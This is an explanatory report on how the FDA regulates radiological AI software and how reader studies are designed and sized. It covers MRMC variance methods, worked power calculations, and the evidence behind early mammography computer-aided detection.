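# Regulatory guidance for evaluating radiological AI: reader studies, margins and sample sizes

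## Device types, accuracy measures and study hypotheses

Radiological AI is software that analyses medical images, such as mammograms, chest X-rays and CT scans, to help clinicians find disease, assess it, or decide which patient to look at first. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell such software, based largely on test results. In a standalone test, the company runs the algorithm by itself on a set of cases (a case is one patient's images) and counts how often it is right. In a reader study, clinicians, called readers, interpret the cases with and without the software's output, and statisticians compare the results. Companies often build these test sets from past patients and include far more disease than a clinic would see, a practice called enrichment.

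The claim that a good result in such a study can support depends on what the software does, which accuracy measure the company chose, and which hypothesis it set out to test.

### What the software does

The FDA groups radiological AI software by task. The binding definitions are in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government keeps up to date online as the eCFR.

Computer-assisted detection (CADe) software marks places on an image that may be abnormal, for instance by circling a cluster of calcium specks on a mammogram. It does not assess what the specks are, and the official definition excludes triage and diagnosis. Computer-assisted diagnosis (CADx) software characterises a lesion someone has already found, for example by scoring how likely it is to be cancer. Software that does both jobs is called CADe/x, and its definition covers fractures and other findings as well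 as cancer.

Computer-assisted triage (CADt) software alerts designated clinicians to a scan in the queue when its analysis suggests an urgent problem. The software is not allowed to mark a location on the original image or remove any case from the queue.

A device's type depends on what the company intends the clinician to do with the output, so the same neural network could be used in devices of different types. The type determines what the company has to prove. When the FDA proposed new rules for some CADe products in 2018, a commenter described three hypothetical products and asked which of them the rules would cover. The agency replied in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) that software marking regions of interest during reading was probably CADe, software giving a quantitative measure of disease risk was probably CADx, and software suggesting an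 order for the worklist was probably CADt.

For CADe and CADx, the maker must demonstrate that the device improves reader performance. For CADe/x, it must show better detection, better diagnosis or both, using readers who match the product's intended users in training, certification and years of experience. A CADt maker must instead show "effective triage", for which the regulation gives faster review of the prioritised images as an example. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the imaging-AI company Harrison.ai to exempt some of this software from review. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA refused partly because methods for testing a detector differ from those for testing software that scores a finding the user has picked out.

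None of the four regulations gives a number of readers, a number of cases or a size of improvement. The test set must hold enough cases from important subgroups for the maker to characterise performance in each, which is the closest the binding text comes to setting a sample size. For CADe and CADe/x, a maker must always show that readers do better with the device, but it does not always have to run a reader study, because the rules list standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies as acceptable testing, "as applicable".

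### Routes to the US market

US law puts medical devices into three classes, which the FDA (2025) summarised in its notice of the Harrison.ai petition. Class I devices need only the general controls that apply to every device. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for a specific type of device. A device is in class III if general and special controls cannot assure its safety and effectiveness, and it either supports life, matters greatly to health or carries a potentially unreasonable risk. All four types of radiology software described above are in class II.

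Most of this software reaches the market through a 510(k). The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate, and the FDA then clears it. By Carey's count, the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025. Because clearance depends on this comparison, the strength of the evidence behind the predicate matters a good deal.

The De Novo route is for new types of device that have low or moderate risk and no predicate. According to the FDA's web page *De Novo Classification Request*, granting a request allows the device to be sold, creates a new regulation for its type, and lets the device serve as a predicate for later 510(k)s. The company Viz.ai used this route for its triage software, ContaCT. It applied in September 2017, and the FDA granted the request on 13 February 2018. Two years later, the FDA's *Classification of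 the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added the new type and its special controls to the federal code. Makers of similar software could then use the 510(k) route.

Premarket approval is the route for class III, which FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes as the most stringent category. Any device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in class III by law, whatever its risk, and stays there until the FDA acts. CADe for mammograms spent years in class III before the FDA moved it to class II in January 2020, together with CADe for breast ultrasound, for lung nodules on X-rays and for tooth decay. The agency cited nearly 20 years of experience with such products and the absence of any medical device report about them in the previous ten. That absence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a radiologist who misses a cancer that the software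 also missed has little reason to report the software.

The main US document on reader studies, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), is guidance and is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". In it, "should" indicates a recommendation, not a requirement, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. Special controls are binding and use "must". The FDA explained in its 2020 order that a triage product that does not comply with them falls outside its class II type and back into class III. The guidance covers CADe but excludes CADx, CADe/x and CADt, and the FDA advises makers of those products to contact the agency.

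### Measures of accuracy

Every measure of accuracy compares the software's output with a reference standard, which is the method used to establish the true answer. This may be a biopsy, a laboratory test, later imaging, or the judgement of a panel of clinicians. Errors in the reference standard cause errors in the measured accuracy. If nobody followed up the patients whose first scan looked clean, some of the cases labelled healthy may already have had cancer, and the study would count the software's correct detections as false positives.

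Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that test negative. The "test" can be the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist using the algorithm. Neither figure means much without the other, because software that flags every image has 100% sensitivity and zero specificity.

Most software produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against 1 minus specificity at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot as one number, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose three diseased cases score 80,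 60 and 30, and three healthy cases score 70, 20 and 10. The diseased case has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC has two limitations for evaluating image reading. First, it averages over thresholds that no clinician would use, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram has to decide whether to call the woman back. The FDA therefore recommends that studies also report sensitivity and specificity, based on the reader's explicit decision rather than one inferred from a rating scale. Second, ordinary ROC analysis ignores location, so a reader who suspects cancer because of a harmless shadow in the left breast gets full credit if the tumour is in the right one. Variants such as the free-response ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the number of false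 marks per set of images, take location into account.

Any figure from a sample carries uncertainty, and a confidence interval expresses how much. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If software flags 90 of 100 diseased cases, its sensitivity is 90%, with an interval of roughly 83% to 94%. With 900 out of 1,000, the interval shrinks to about 88% to 92%. With 9 out of 10 it runs from about 60% to 98%, which is close to useless. (A reader study has more uncertainty still, because readers differ from one another as well as cases.)

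Only diseased cases count towards sensitivity, which is why studies enrich their samples with them. Where 1% of patients have the disease, a company would need images from about 10,000 people to get 100 diseased cases. If it selects diseased cases from an archive, it can do the study with images from a few hundred people.

### From the enriched test set to the clinic

A doctor looking at a flagged scan wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. This probability, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is, so enrichment distorts it. Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 cases from each of two populations.

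| | Half the cases diseased | 1% of the cases diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased cases | 500 | 10 |
| Diseased cases flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Healthy cases | 500 | 990 |
| Healthy cases flagged | 50 | 99 |
| All flagged cases | 500 | 108 |
| Positive predictive value | 450/500 = 90% | 9/108 = about 8% |

The software has not changed at all. In the enriched set nine flags in ten are correct, and in the clinic eleven in twelve are false alarms, because there are so many more healthy people to be wrong about. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for the share of cases with disease, the general formula is:

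PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

The software would need a specificity of about 99.9% to reach a positive predictive value of 90% again in the second population at the same sensitivity. A predictive value from an enriched test set therefore does not describe performance in the clinic. A company can recalculate it, but the FDA points out that this requires an estimate of prevalence from outside the study.

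Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend mathematically on prevalence, but enriching a study with cancer cases can still change them by changing how readers behave. A radiologist who notices that half the cases have cancer may start to call cancer more readily, an effect the FDA's guidance calls context bias. Some studies also deliberately include hard cases, a design the guidance calls a stress test. If the software helps most on hard cases, its benefit will look larger than it would in ordinary work. The FDA still encourages stress tests because they examine important subgroups and can need fewer cases. Enrichment and case difficulty affect a comparison of the same readers on the same cases, with and without the software, less than they affect the absolute percentages, though the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary work either.

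### Three hypotheses and the claims they support

Before a study begins, its designers write down the claim it has to support. The statistician then assumes the claim is false and checks whether the data rule that out. Below, A stands for the chosen accuracy measure, such as AUC or sensitivity.

A superiority hypothesis holds that accuracy is higher with the software than with the comparator, which is usually unaided reading:

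A(aided) − A(unaided) > 0

The study succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above zero. This is the hypothesis behind "improves reading", and it naturally fits the special controls on CADe and CADx. It sets no minimum size for the improvement, so with enough readers and cases, a gain of half a percentage point will pass. The FDA ties effectiveness to "clinically significant results" but gives no figure for them.

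Non-inferiority is a weaker hypothesis, and makers reach for it when they want to say "as good as". It holds that the new method is not worse than the comparator by more than a margin, δ:

A(new) − A(comparator) > −δ

The comparator might be a radiologist, a pair of radiologists or the predicate device. The designers choose δ in advance by judging how much lost accuracy is tolerable, and the claim is only as sound as that judgement. If δ is five points, a successful study shows that the device is probably no more than five points worse than the comparator, which is a weaker claim than "as good as".

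The remaining option drops the comparator. The designers fix a performance goal, G, such as a sensitivity of 80%, and the study has to show that the software exceeds it:

A(new) > G

This hypothesis can support the claim that the software "meets the standard", but it cannot show that readers improve or that the software would match a radiologist on the same cases. It is also the hypothesis most affected by the choice of cases, because G is fixed while the difficulty of the test set can vary. For example, a sensitivity above 80% is easy to reach on large, obvious tumours.

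One set of results can pass some of these tests and fail others. In a hypothetical study, readers reach a sensitivity of 84% unaided and 86% aided. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to +5 points, and the interval for aided sensitivity runs from 81% to 90%. The study doesn't show superiority, since the difference could be zero or slightly negative, but it does show non-inferiority with a five-point margin and meets a goal of 80%. The maker could truthfully say that aided reading was non-inferior and met the goal, but not that the software improved reading. If the difference were instead −3 points, with an interval from −4.5 to −1.5, aided reading would be demonstrably worse than unaided reading but still non-inferior by the five-point margin.

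Statistical power is the chance that a study will confirm its hypothesis if the software is as good as its designers believe. Suppose the true sensitivity is 90% and the goal is 80%. With 100 diseased cases, the software has to flag at least 88 for the lower end of the 95% interval to clear the goal, and it will do so about 80% of the time. With 50 diseased cases, it has to flag at least 46, and the chance drops to about 43%, so the smaller study would fail good software more often than not. A small study can also make inferior software look as accurate as radiologists, because it will often find "no significant difference" when it is too small to detect one. A company that reports this result as equal accuracy has not named a margin and ruled out a loss larger than that.

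## Multi-reader statistics and study size, 1992 to 2026

The power figures above were for an algorithm running alone, where the only random variation comes from which cases the company collects. A reader study adds variation from which readers take part, and readers can differ a great deal. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, cite a breast-imaging study in which individual readers' AUCs ranged from 0.631 to 0.905.

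The usual remedy is a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, in which several readers interpret the cases under each condition, such as aided and unaided. Statisticians only worked out in the 1990s how to calculate a confidence interval that reflects chance variation in both the readers and the cases selected. The same calculation determines how many readers and cases a study needs.

### One reader, or many counted as one

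A confidence interval based on one radiologist reading 200 cases describes how that radiologist would do on other cases. It does not show how other radiologists would do, no matter how many cases are in the study.

Pooling several readers' answers as if one person had given them all usually makes the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose ten readers interpret the same 100 diseased cases and each catches 90 of them. Pooling gives 900 correct answers out of 1,000, with an interval of about 88% to 92%. But if all ten readers miss the same ten tumours, the last nine add no information about how hard the cases are, and the interval should be 83% to 94%, the same as for 90 out of 100. Real readers agree only partly, so the correct width for these ten readers usually lies between the two. An interval meant to cover other readers has to be wider still.

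Pooling also distorts the ROC curve. One reader's score of 60 may express the same suspicion as another's 40, and mixing the two scales makes both readers look worse at ranking cases than they are. ROCFIT, an older program for fitting ROC curves, analyses one reader at a time, which forces researchers with several readers to pool their scores, according to *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by comparison with gold standard ROC software*.

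A subtler mistake is to keep the readers separate but let only the cases vary. Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the existing data and recalculates the result for each. *Docs are ROCs* (2020), a paper on estimating doctors' average performance, criticises an earlier method for redrawing cases but not readers, which makes the standard error too small.

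### From pseudovalues to the one-shot estimator

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published their method in 1992. *Chapter 16 DBM method background*, from an online textbook, describes it as the first truly successful way to analyse MRMC data. The obstacle was that analysis of variance, the standard tool for dividing variation among its sources, needs a number for each case, and an AUC can only be calculated for a set of cases.

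Their solution was the jackknife. For each reader and condition, the analyst calculates the AUC from all N cases, removes one case, and calculates it again. The removed case then gets a "pseudovalue":

pseudovalue = N × AUC(all cases) − (N − 1) × AUC(without this case)

If the AUC is 0.900 with all 200 cases and 0.899 with one removed, that case's pseudovalue is 200 × 0.900 − 199 × 0.899 = 1.099. This is above 0.900 because the reader got the case right more clearly than most. With a pseudovalue for every case, reader and condition, the analyst can run an ordinary analysis of variance that accounts for both readers and cases.

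Pseudovalues are awkward, though, because no reader produces them directly. In 1995 Obuchowski and Rockette proposed a model that instead uses the AUCs themselves, one per reader per condition, and allows for the fact that errors in these AUCs are correlated because everyone read the same cases. *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* (2005) showed that the two methods' test statistics have the same form, although the methods look quite different.

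Stephen Hillis, a biostatistician at the University of Iowa, then did much of the work of unifying and repairing the two. One repair concerned the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information lies behind a variance estimate. If they are too low, a difference has to be unreasonably large to count as significant. Hillis derived a formula that accounts for the cases as well as the readers. In a worked example with 7 readers and 148 cases, Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, get 29 degrees of freedom, whereas an analysis that ignores variation between cases has 6. To be significant, the difference between conditions has to reach about 2.04 standard errors with 29 degrees of freedom and 2.45 with 6.

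Hillis also extended the Obuchowski-Rockette method to designs in which not every reader reads every case, which nobody has done for the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method. Both methods remain in use. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports an Obuchowski-Rockette analysis, and *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* uses the pseudovalues of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method.

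In 2006 Brandon Gallas, a statistician at the FDA, proposed another way to estimate the variance of the AUC, which he called a "one-shot" estimate. Because the usual AUC is an average over pairs of diseased and healthy cases, its variance is an exact weighted sum of a few simpler averages, such as how often two readers both rank the same pair correctly. The analyst calculates these averages once, with no resampling. The weights depend only on the study's layout, so a planner can keep the averages from a pilot and change the weights to fit a different number of readers, a different mix of diseased and healthy cases, or a different design. The method works only for measures with this structure, while the Obuchowski-Rockette method works for any accuracy measure. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (Wen and Gallas, 2023) provides a similar tool for studies of software that measures something,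 such as the size of a tumour, which test how closely two sets of measurements agree.

Statisticians check these methods on simulated readers whose true accuracy they know, most often with a model that Roe and Metz proposed in 1997. Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, points out that the simulations meant to represent "no difference" gave two tests the same average AUC but let them differ in other ways, so they left out the simplest case, in which the two tests are identical.

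### The variance formula, term by term

Suppose J readers each read all the cases with and without the software. The result of interest is the mean gain in AUC across readers. Under the Obuchowski-Rockette model its variance is:

Variance = (2/J) × [V_TR + V_e − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

- V_TR is the test-by-reader variance. It measures how much the software's true benefit differs from one reader to another, and equals half the variance of the readers' true gains.
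- V_e is the error variance in a single measured AUC. It comes from the luck of which cases are in the set and from the reader's own inconsistency, since the same person may judge the same image differently on another day.
- Cov1 is the covariance between the errors in one reader's aided and unaided AUCs. An easy set of cases raises both, so this part of the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.
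- Cov2 is the covariance between two readers' errors under the same condition. They read the same cases, so they tend to do too well or too badly together.
- Cov3 is the covariance between one reader's error with the software and a different reader's error without it.

The formula follows from the J individual gains. Each has a variance of 2(V_TR + V_e − Cov1), and any two have a covariance of 2(Cov2 − Cov3), because a set of cases that suits the software inflates every reader's gain. Averaging the J gains divides the variance term by J but barely reduces the covariance term.

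The formula does not include readers' general skill because each reader serves as their own comparison. A skilled radiologist and a mediocre one count equally if the software helps them by the same amount.

V_e and the three covariances are inversely proportional to the number of cases, so doubling the cases halves them. V_TR doesn't change, because it describes the readers rather than the sample of images.

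### A sizing example

In an invented example, a planned study has 200 cases, a true mean gain in AUC of 0.05, V_TR = 0.0002, V_e − Cov1 = 0.0006 and Cov2 − Cov3 = 0.0001. This V_TR implies that about 95% of readers have a true gain between 0.01 and 0.09.

With 10 readers, the bracket comes to 0.0002 + 0.0006 + 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0017. Multiplying by 2/10 gives a variance of 0.00034, whose square root, 0.0184, is the standard error. The true gain is therefore 2.71 standard errors. The measured gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, which by the normal approximation happens about 77% of the time.

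| Readers | Cases | Standard error | Power for a gain of 0.05 | Smallest gain with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.0184 | 77% | 0.052 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.0164 | 86% | 0.046 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.0138 | 95% | 0.039 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0.0141 | 94% | 0.040 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.0063 | Nearly 100% | 0.018 |

Doubling either the readers or the cases raises the total from 4,000 readings to 8,000, but in this example doubling the cases reduces the variance much more. Ten readers with 400 cases give a slightly lower variance than every radiologist in the world reading the original 200. However many readers the company adds, the variance cannot fall below 2(Cov2 − Cov3), or 0.0002, because they all read the same cases and chance in the selection of those cases affects them all.

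Adding only cases also leaves a minimum variance, which with 10 readers is 2 × V_TR/10, or 0.00004. That is too low to matter when the gain is 0.05, but these 10 readers could not reliably show a gain of 0.01 even with a million cases. If readers varied more in how much they benefited, the minimum would be higher and adding readers would help more.

The normal approximation overstates the power of small studies. The error is minor with 10 readers and 200 cases, where using Hillis's degrees of freedom gives a power of about 76%. With 5 readers, the approximation gives 63%, while using Hillis's degrees of freedom gives only about 55%.

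The assumed gain matters even more. If the software's true benefit were 0.03, the study with 10 readers and 200 cases would have about 37% power. Hillis and Schartz advise researchers to start from the smallest gain that would matter clinically. They acknowledge that researchers often assume a larger gain because they cannot afford the study they need, in which case a useful benefit may well go undetected.

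### Readers as a sample, or only these readers

The formula treats readers as random, that is, as a sample from a larger population of readers. An analyst can also treat them as fixed. The result then applies only to the readers in the study, reading new cases, so V_TR drops out and the interval gets narrower.

Hillis and Schartz show how many fewer cases a study needs when its readers are treated as fixed rather than random. They use an older study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display. The study had 114 patients, 45 of them with a tear. One display had an AUC 0.044 higher than the other, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088. To detect a difference of 0.05 with 80% power, a new study with five readers would need 213 cases if the readers were treated as random and 126 if they were treated as fixed.

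An analysis can also treat the cases as fixed and the readers as random, so that its result applies to other readers looking at the same images. With 7 readers and 148 cases, power is 80% when both are random, 90% when only the readers are fixed and 94% when only the cases are fixed. The study and data are the same in all three analyses, so power is higher in the last two only because their results don't generalize beyond the readers or the cases studied.

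A company that wants to sell software to hospitals needs the random-reader analysis, because the radiologists who will use the software were not in the study. That analysis assumes that the study's readers represent those radiologists. Treating five volunteers from one teaching hospital as random readers does not make them a representative sample of the country's radiologists. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a claim about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and calling the result a first step. They also complain that many papers never state which population the conclusion covers.

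### Fully crossed and split-plot designs

In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case under every condition. This gives the most power for a given number of readers and cases, but the workload is heavy. With 400 cases and two conditions, each reader must complete 800 readings.

Split-plot designs divide the cases among the readers. In one version, each reader gets a separate batch of cases and reads it both with and without the software. Chance variation in the cases then no longer affects the readers in common, so Cov2 and Cov3 become zero. In the sizing example, 10 readers with 80 cases each would match the precision of 10 readers who all read the same 200. Each reader does 160 readings instead of 400, but the company has to find 800 cases and establish the true answer for each. This is worthwhile if radiologists' time is expensive and confirmed cases are cheap. A compromise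 is to split the readers and cases into groups, with each reader reading all the cases in their group.

Another split-plot design gives the software to one group of readers and withholds it from another. This is much less efficient, because differences in skill between the groups no longer cancel out. Using the aorta data, Hillis and Schartz found that this design needs 20 readers and 2,700 readings to match the power of a fully crossed study with 8 readers, 2,144 readings and almost the same number of cases. The design makes sense mainly when each reader can work under only one condition, for example because of their training.

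### Published sizes and the evidence behind them

For the same aorta data, Hillis and Schartz report several combinations of random readers and cases that give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in a fully crossed study. The last column is the product of readers, cases and the two conditions.

| Readers | Cases needed | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | – |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
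| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

The total amount of reading hardly changes between five readers and eight, so a company could use more readers or more cases, whichever are easier to get. With three readers, their program stopped searching at 2,000 cases, but their formulas imply that no number of cases would have been enough. Power would level off at a little over 60%, because three readers provide too little information about how much readers differ.

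These numbers apply only to studies that resemble the aorta study. The same calculation covers non-inferiority, where a margin of 0.03 and an expected gain of 0.02 require the same numbers as detecting a difference of 0.05.

Ideally the variances come from a pilot study of the actual software. Without one, the designers have to guess them. In an example from Hillis and Schartz, a researcher expects an AUC of at least 0.85 and thinks most readers' true gains will fall within a range of 0.06, which corresponds to a V_TR of about 0.0001. Given cautious guesses for the correlations, the program calculates that six readers would need 172 cases to detect a gain of 0.06.

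The published evidence for such guesses is thin. The cautious correlation comes from a paper covering 20 studies, but all 20 were subsets of two original studies that used the same 529 cases and two groups of six readers. The same paper's figures for V_TR seem wrong, because 14 of the 20 exceed 0.125, the largest value possible if every reader does at least as well as chance. Few researchers publish their variance estimates, though doing so would be the easiest way to improve the evidence.

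Some studies justify their size in other ways. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* describes a Singapore study with 17 readers and 500 cases. The paper cites the advice to use at least four readers and argues that the interval for any one reader's AUC would be no wider than 0.227. That claim concerns a single reader's accuracy and doesn't show that the study could detect the difference the software makes.

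### iMRMC and a study sized from a pilot

The FDA offers free software, iMRMC, that carries out Gallas's calculation. Yu and colleagues at the agency used it to plan a study of AI that reconstructs MRI scans. A scanner works faster if it collects less data, and a neural network can then clean up the resulting image. To find out whether fine detail survives, the researchers inserted either a short line or a pair of dots into synthetic brain images and tested whether an observer could tell the two apart.

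People cannot do this for many thousands of images, so the team trained another neural network, known as a model observer, to stand in for them. The reader study checked whether the model observer performed like trained readers who were not physicians, with a similarity margin of 0.1 in the proportion of correct answers, which is equivalent to AUC for this task. This margin does not mean that the FDA team would accept a loss of 0.1 from AI reconstruction.

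In the pilot, three readers each judged the same 50 pairs of images. iMRMC produced four averages:

- A reader was right on a given pair 93.33% of the time.
- The same reader was right on two different pairs 87.12% of the time.
- Two readers were both right on the same pair 90.67% of the time.
- Two readers were both right on two different pairs 87.11% of the time.

The team chose a split-plot design in which each pair of images goes to only one reader. No two readers share a pair, so the third average drops out, and the variance of the readers' mean score reduces to:

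Variance = (0.9333 − 0.8712)/cases + (0.8712 − 0.8711)/readers

With 640 cases and 4 readers, this variance is about 0.00012. Adding a similar amount for uncertainty in the model observer's score gives a standard error of 0.0155, which was the team's target. Each reader therefore got 160 pairs and read them under all four combinations of two reconstruction methods and two scanning speeds.

The calculation is careful, but its last term is weak. The pilot data, from just three readers, implied that readers' true scores differ by a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. If the real figure had been five points, the standard error with 4 readers would have been about 0.029, and the study would probably have failed to show similarity. All four intervals stayed within the margin, but only narrowly. The upper end was 0.095 in two of the four comparisons, and one of these two intervals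 was noticeably wider than planned.

After validating the model observer in this way, the team found that AI reconstruction scored better on standard measures of image quality but lost detail. At about five times the normal scanning speed, the AUC for the smallest signals, which were 4 mm long, was roughly 25% lower than on full scans without AI.

### A study with three readers and no power calculation

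In *MSK-LLaVA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a model that drafts reports on X-rays of bones and joints. Three non-radiologist physicians, each with less than a year of emergency department experience, read 116 examinations with and without the model's draft reports and heat maps of possible fractures. With the model's help, their accuracy in detecting fractures rose from 88.2% to 94.3%, a gain of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 10.9).

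To get that interval, the team averaged the three readers' results on each examination, took the difference between aided and unaided reading, and divided the standard deviation of the 116 differences by the square root of 116. This is a fixed-reader analysis because it treats only the examinations as a sample. The authors state this in their supplement, and it matches the advice for studies with fewer than four readers. The analysis supports the conclusion that these three physicians would also do better with assistance on other X-rays of the same kind. The paper's conclusion that assistance "may improve fracture detection among nonradiologist physicians" extends to other physicians, whom the interval does not cover.

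The three readers gained 4.3, 7.8 and 6.0 points. These gains are fairly consistent, so an analysis that treated readers as random might not have widened the interval much. A paired t test on the three gains would give an interval of 1.8 to 10.3 points, which applies to other physicians but only on these 116 examinations. Neither interval covers new physicians reading new X-rays, which is what a hospital would want to know about.

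Using accuracy as the main outcome also affects the result. Sensitivity rose by 17.7 percentage points and specificity fell by 1.9, though the fall could easily be due to chance. Because 41% of the examinations showed a fracture, the rise in sensitivity far outweighed the fall in specificity. If only 10% had shown one, the two changes would have left overall accuracy almost exactly the same.

Lee and colleagues did no power calculation beforehand. This doesn't invalidate the finding, since a finished study's confidence interval shows how precise it was. The interval here runs from about one extra correct reading in 90 to one in 9, so the benefit could be trivial or large. But they give no reason for choosing three readers and 116 examinations, whereas the FDA recommends that a company submitting a study of detection software justify both numbers, statistically and clinically.

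## Early mammography software in trials and in practice, 1998 to 2015

The FDA approved the first CADe product for mammograms, the M1000 ImageChecker, years before it advised companies to justify their numbers of readers and cases. According to its approval record, the FDA received the application in December 1997 and approved it on 26 June 1998. R2 Technology, a Californian company, made the device, which scanned mammogram films with a laser and marked suspicious areas on a monitor. Radiologists had to read the films as usual first, then recheck the areas it had marked.

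### The evidence for the ImageChecker

The FDA (1998) announced that the device had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 in 100 cancers to almost 88 in company studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. The higher figure looks like a projection and fits the results that Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues published in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (2000), probably from the same research.

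Researchers collected 1,083 cancers that screening had found at 13 centres. For 427 of them, they also had the woman's previous screening mammogram, which had not led to a diagnosis. Panels of radiologists reviewed these earlier films without knowing the outcome. The researchers estimated from the panels' judgements that 115 of the 427 women should have been recalled for more tests. The software marked the cancer in 89 of these 115 cases, or 77%.

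The FDA estimated in its announcement that radiologists miss 20 of every 100 cancers, about half of them through oversight. If the software marked 77% of the ten overlooked cancers and the radiologist acted on every mark, detection would rise from 80 to 87.7 cancers per 100.

Only 14 radiologists in this study used the software. As a check on false alarms, the team compared their recall rates, which were 8.3% before installation and 7.6% after. The team did not compare how many cancers radiologists found with and without the software. The published evidence therefore showed that the software could mark missed cancers, but not that radiologists performed better with it.

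Diagnostic Imaging reported that R2 tested a newer version of its software on the cases behind the 1998 approval. For one version, R2 claimed that the software could lead to early detection of 30,500 additional cancers for every 100,000 that screening already found. In February 2002, according to a copy of the FDA record on the website beudamed, the agency let R2 replace this with a claim of early detection for "up to 23.4%" of cancers in women with a mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier. R2 was probably still relying on the same 427 women, because the new claim's confidence interval, 19.4% to 27.4%, is exactly what 100 cancers out of 427 would give.

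### Two rivals with the same kind of evidence

In January 2002 the FDA approved two competitors, Second Look and MammoReader. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) presents the evidence for Second Look, and the consultancy Innolitics reproduces the equivalent document for MammoReader on its page *SECOND LOOK*.

| | ImageChecker | Second Look | MammoReader |
|---|---|---|---|
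| Earlier mammograms of women with cancer | 427 | 377 | 327 |
| Radiologists judging them | Panels, blinded | Three, blinded | Three per case, who also saw the later films |
| Projected benefit | 77% of missed cancers marked | At least 26% fewer missed cancers | 23% of cancers found earlier |
| Radiologists in the recall test | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Recall rate without and with the software | 8.3%, 7.6% | 16.6%, 17.2% | 15.1%, 18.1% |

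To project the benefit of Second Look, the company weighted each cancer the software had marked by the share of the three panel radiologists who had independently asked for more tests at that spot. The FDA called the result a minimum, but the panel was unusually ready to ask for tests. After excluding the 177 mammograms on which someone pointed to the eventual cancer, at least one of the three radiologists wanted tests in 136 of the remaining 200 (68%). If three radiologists had each independently asked for tests at the 16.6% rate in the company's own clinical study, at least one would have done so in about 42%. A radiologist in a busy clinic, where nearly all marks are false, might dismiss a mark that would have convinced the panel.

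In that clinical study, ten radiologists read 3,946 mammograms, then looked at the software's marks and added 20 women to the 657 they already wanted to recall. The FDA called the increase statistically insignificant because the two confidence intervals overlapped. That comparison suits two separate groups of women, but here the radiologists judged the same films twice, a few minutes apart. The increase was small but not due to chance. The summary doesn't say whether any of the 20 had cancer.

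The FDA's summary for MammoReader warns that the 23% may be too high, because the radiologists knew where the cancer was when they judged the earlier film. The rise in recalls was statistically significant in the company's analysis, but six radiologists recalled more women with the software, three recalled fewer and one recalled the same number. A paired t test on the ten differences, which treats the radiologists as a sample, gives a confidence interval for the rise of −0.6 to 6.6 percentage points. The recall test used 300 consecutive screening examinations, which would contain one or two cancers, too few to measure any gain in detection.

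These projections were soon published as results. The Second Look study was published as *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003). The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004) was about a study in which the software had retrospectively marked 71% of missed cancers.

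### Fenton's study of clinics that adopted the software

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues (2007) studied mammography in ordinary clinics. Their study covered 43 clinics in three states and more than 222,000 women from 1998 to 2002, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. They linked 429,345 mammograms to cancer registries and counted a cancer as missed if it was diagnosed within a year of a negative mammogram. Seven of the clinics adopted the ImageChecker during the study.

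| At the seven clinics | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The increases in recalls and biopsies are far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on sensitivity is much weaker, because only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with the software. A rough interval for the change in sensitivity is −3 to +10 percentage points, which includes the eight-point gain that the FDA had announced. Fenton's team calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to settle the question.

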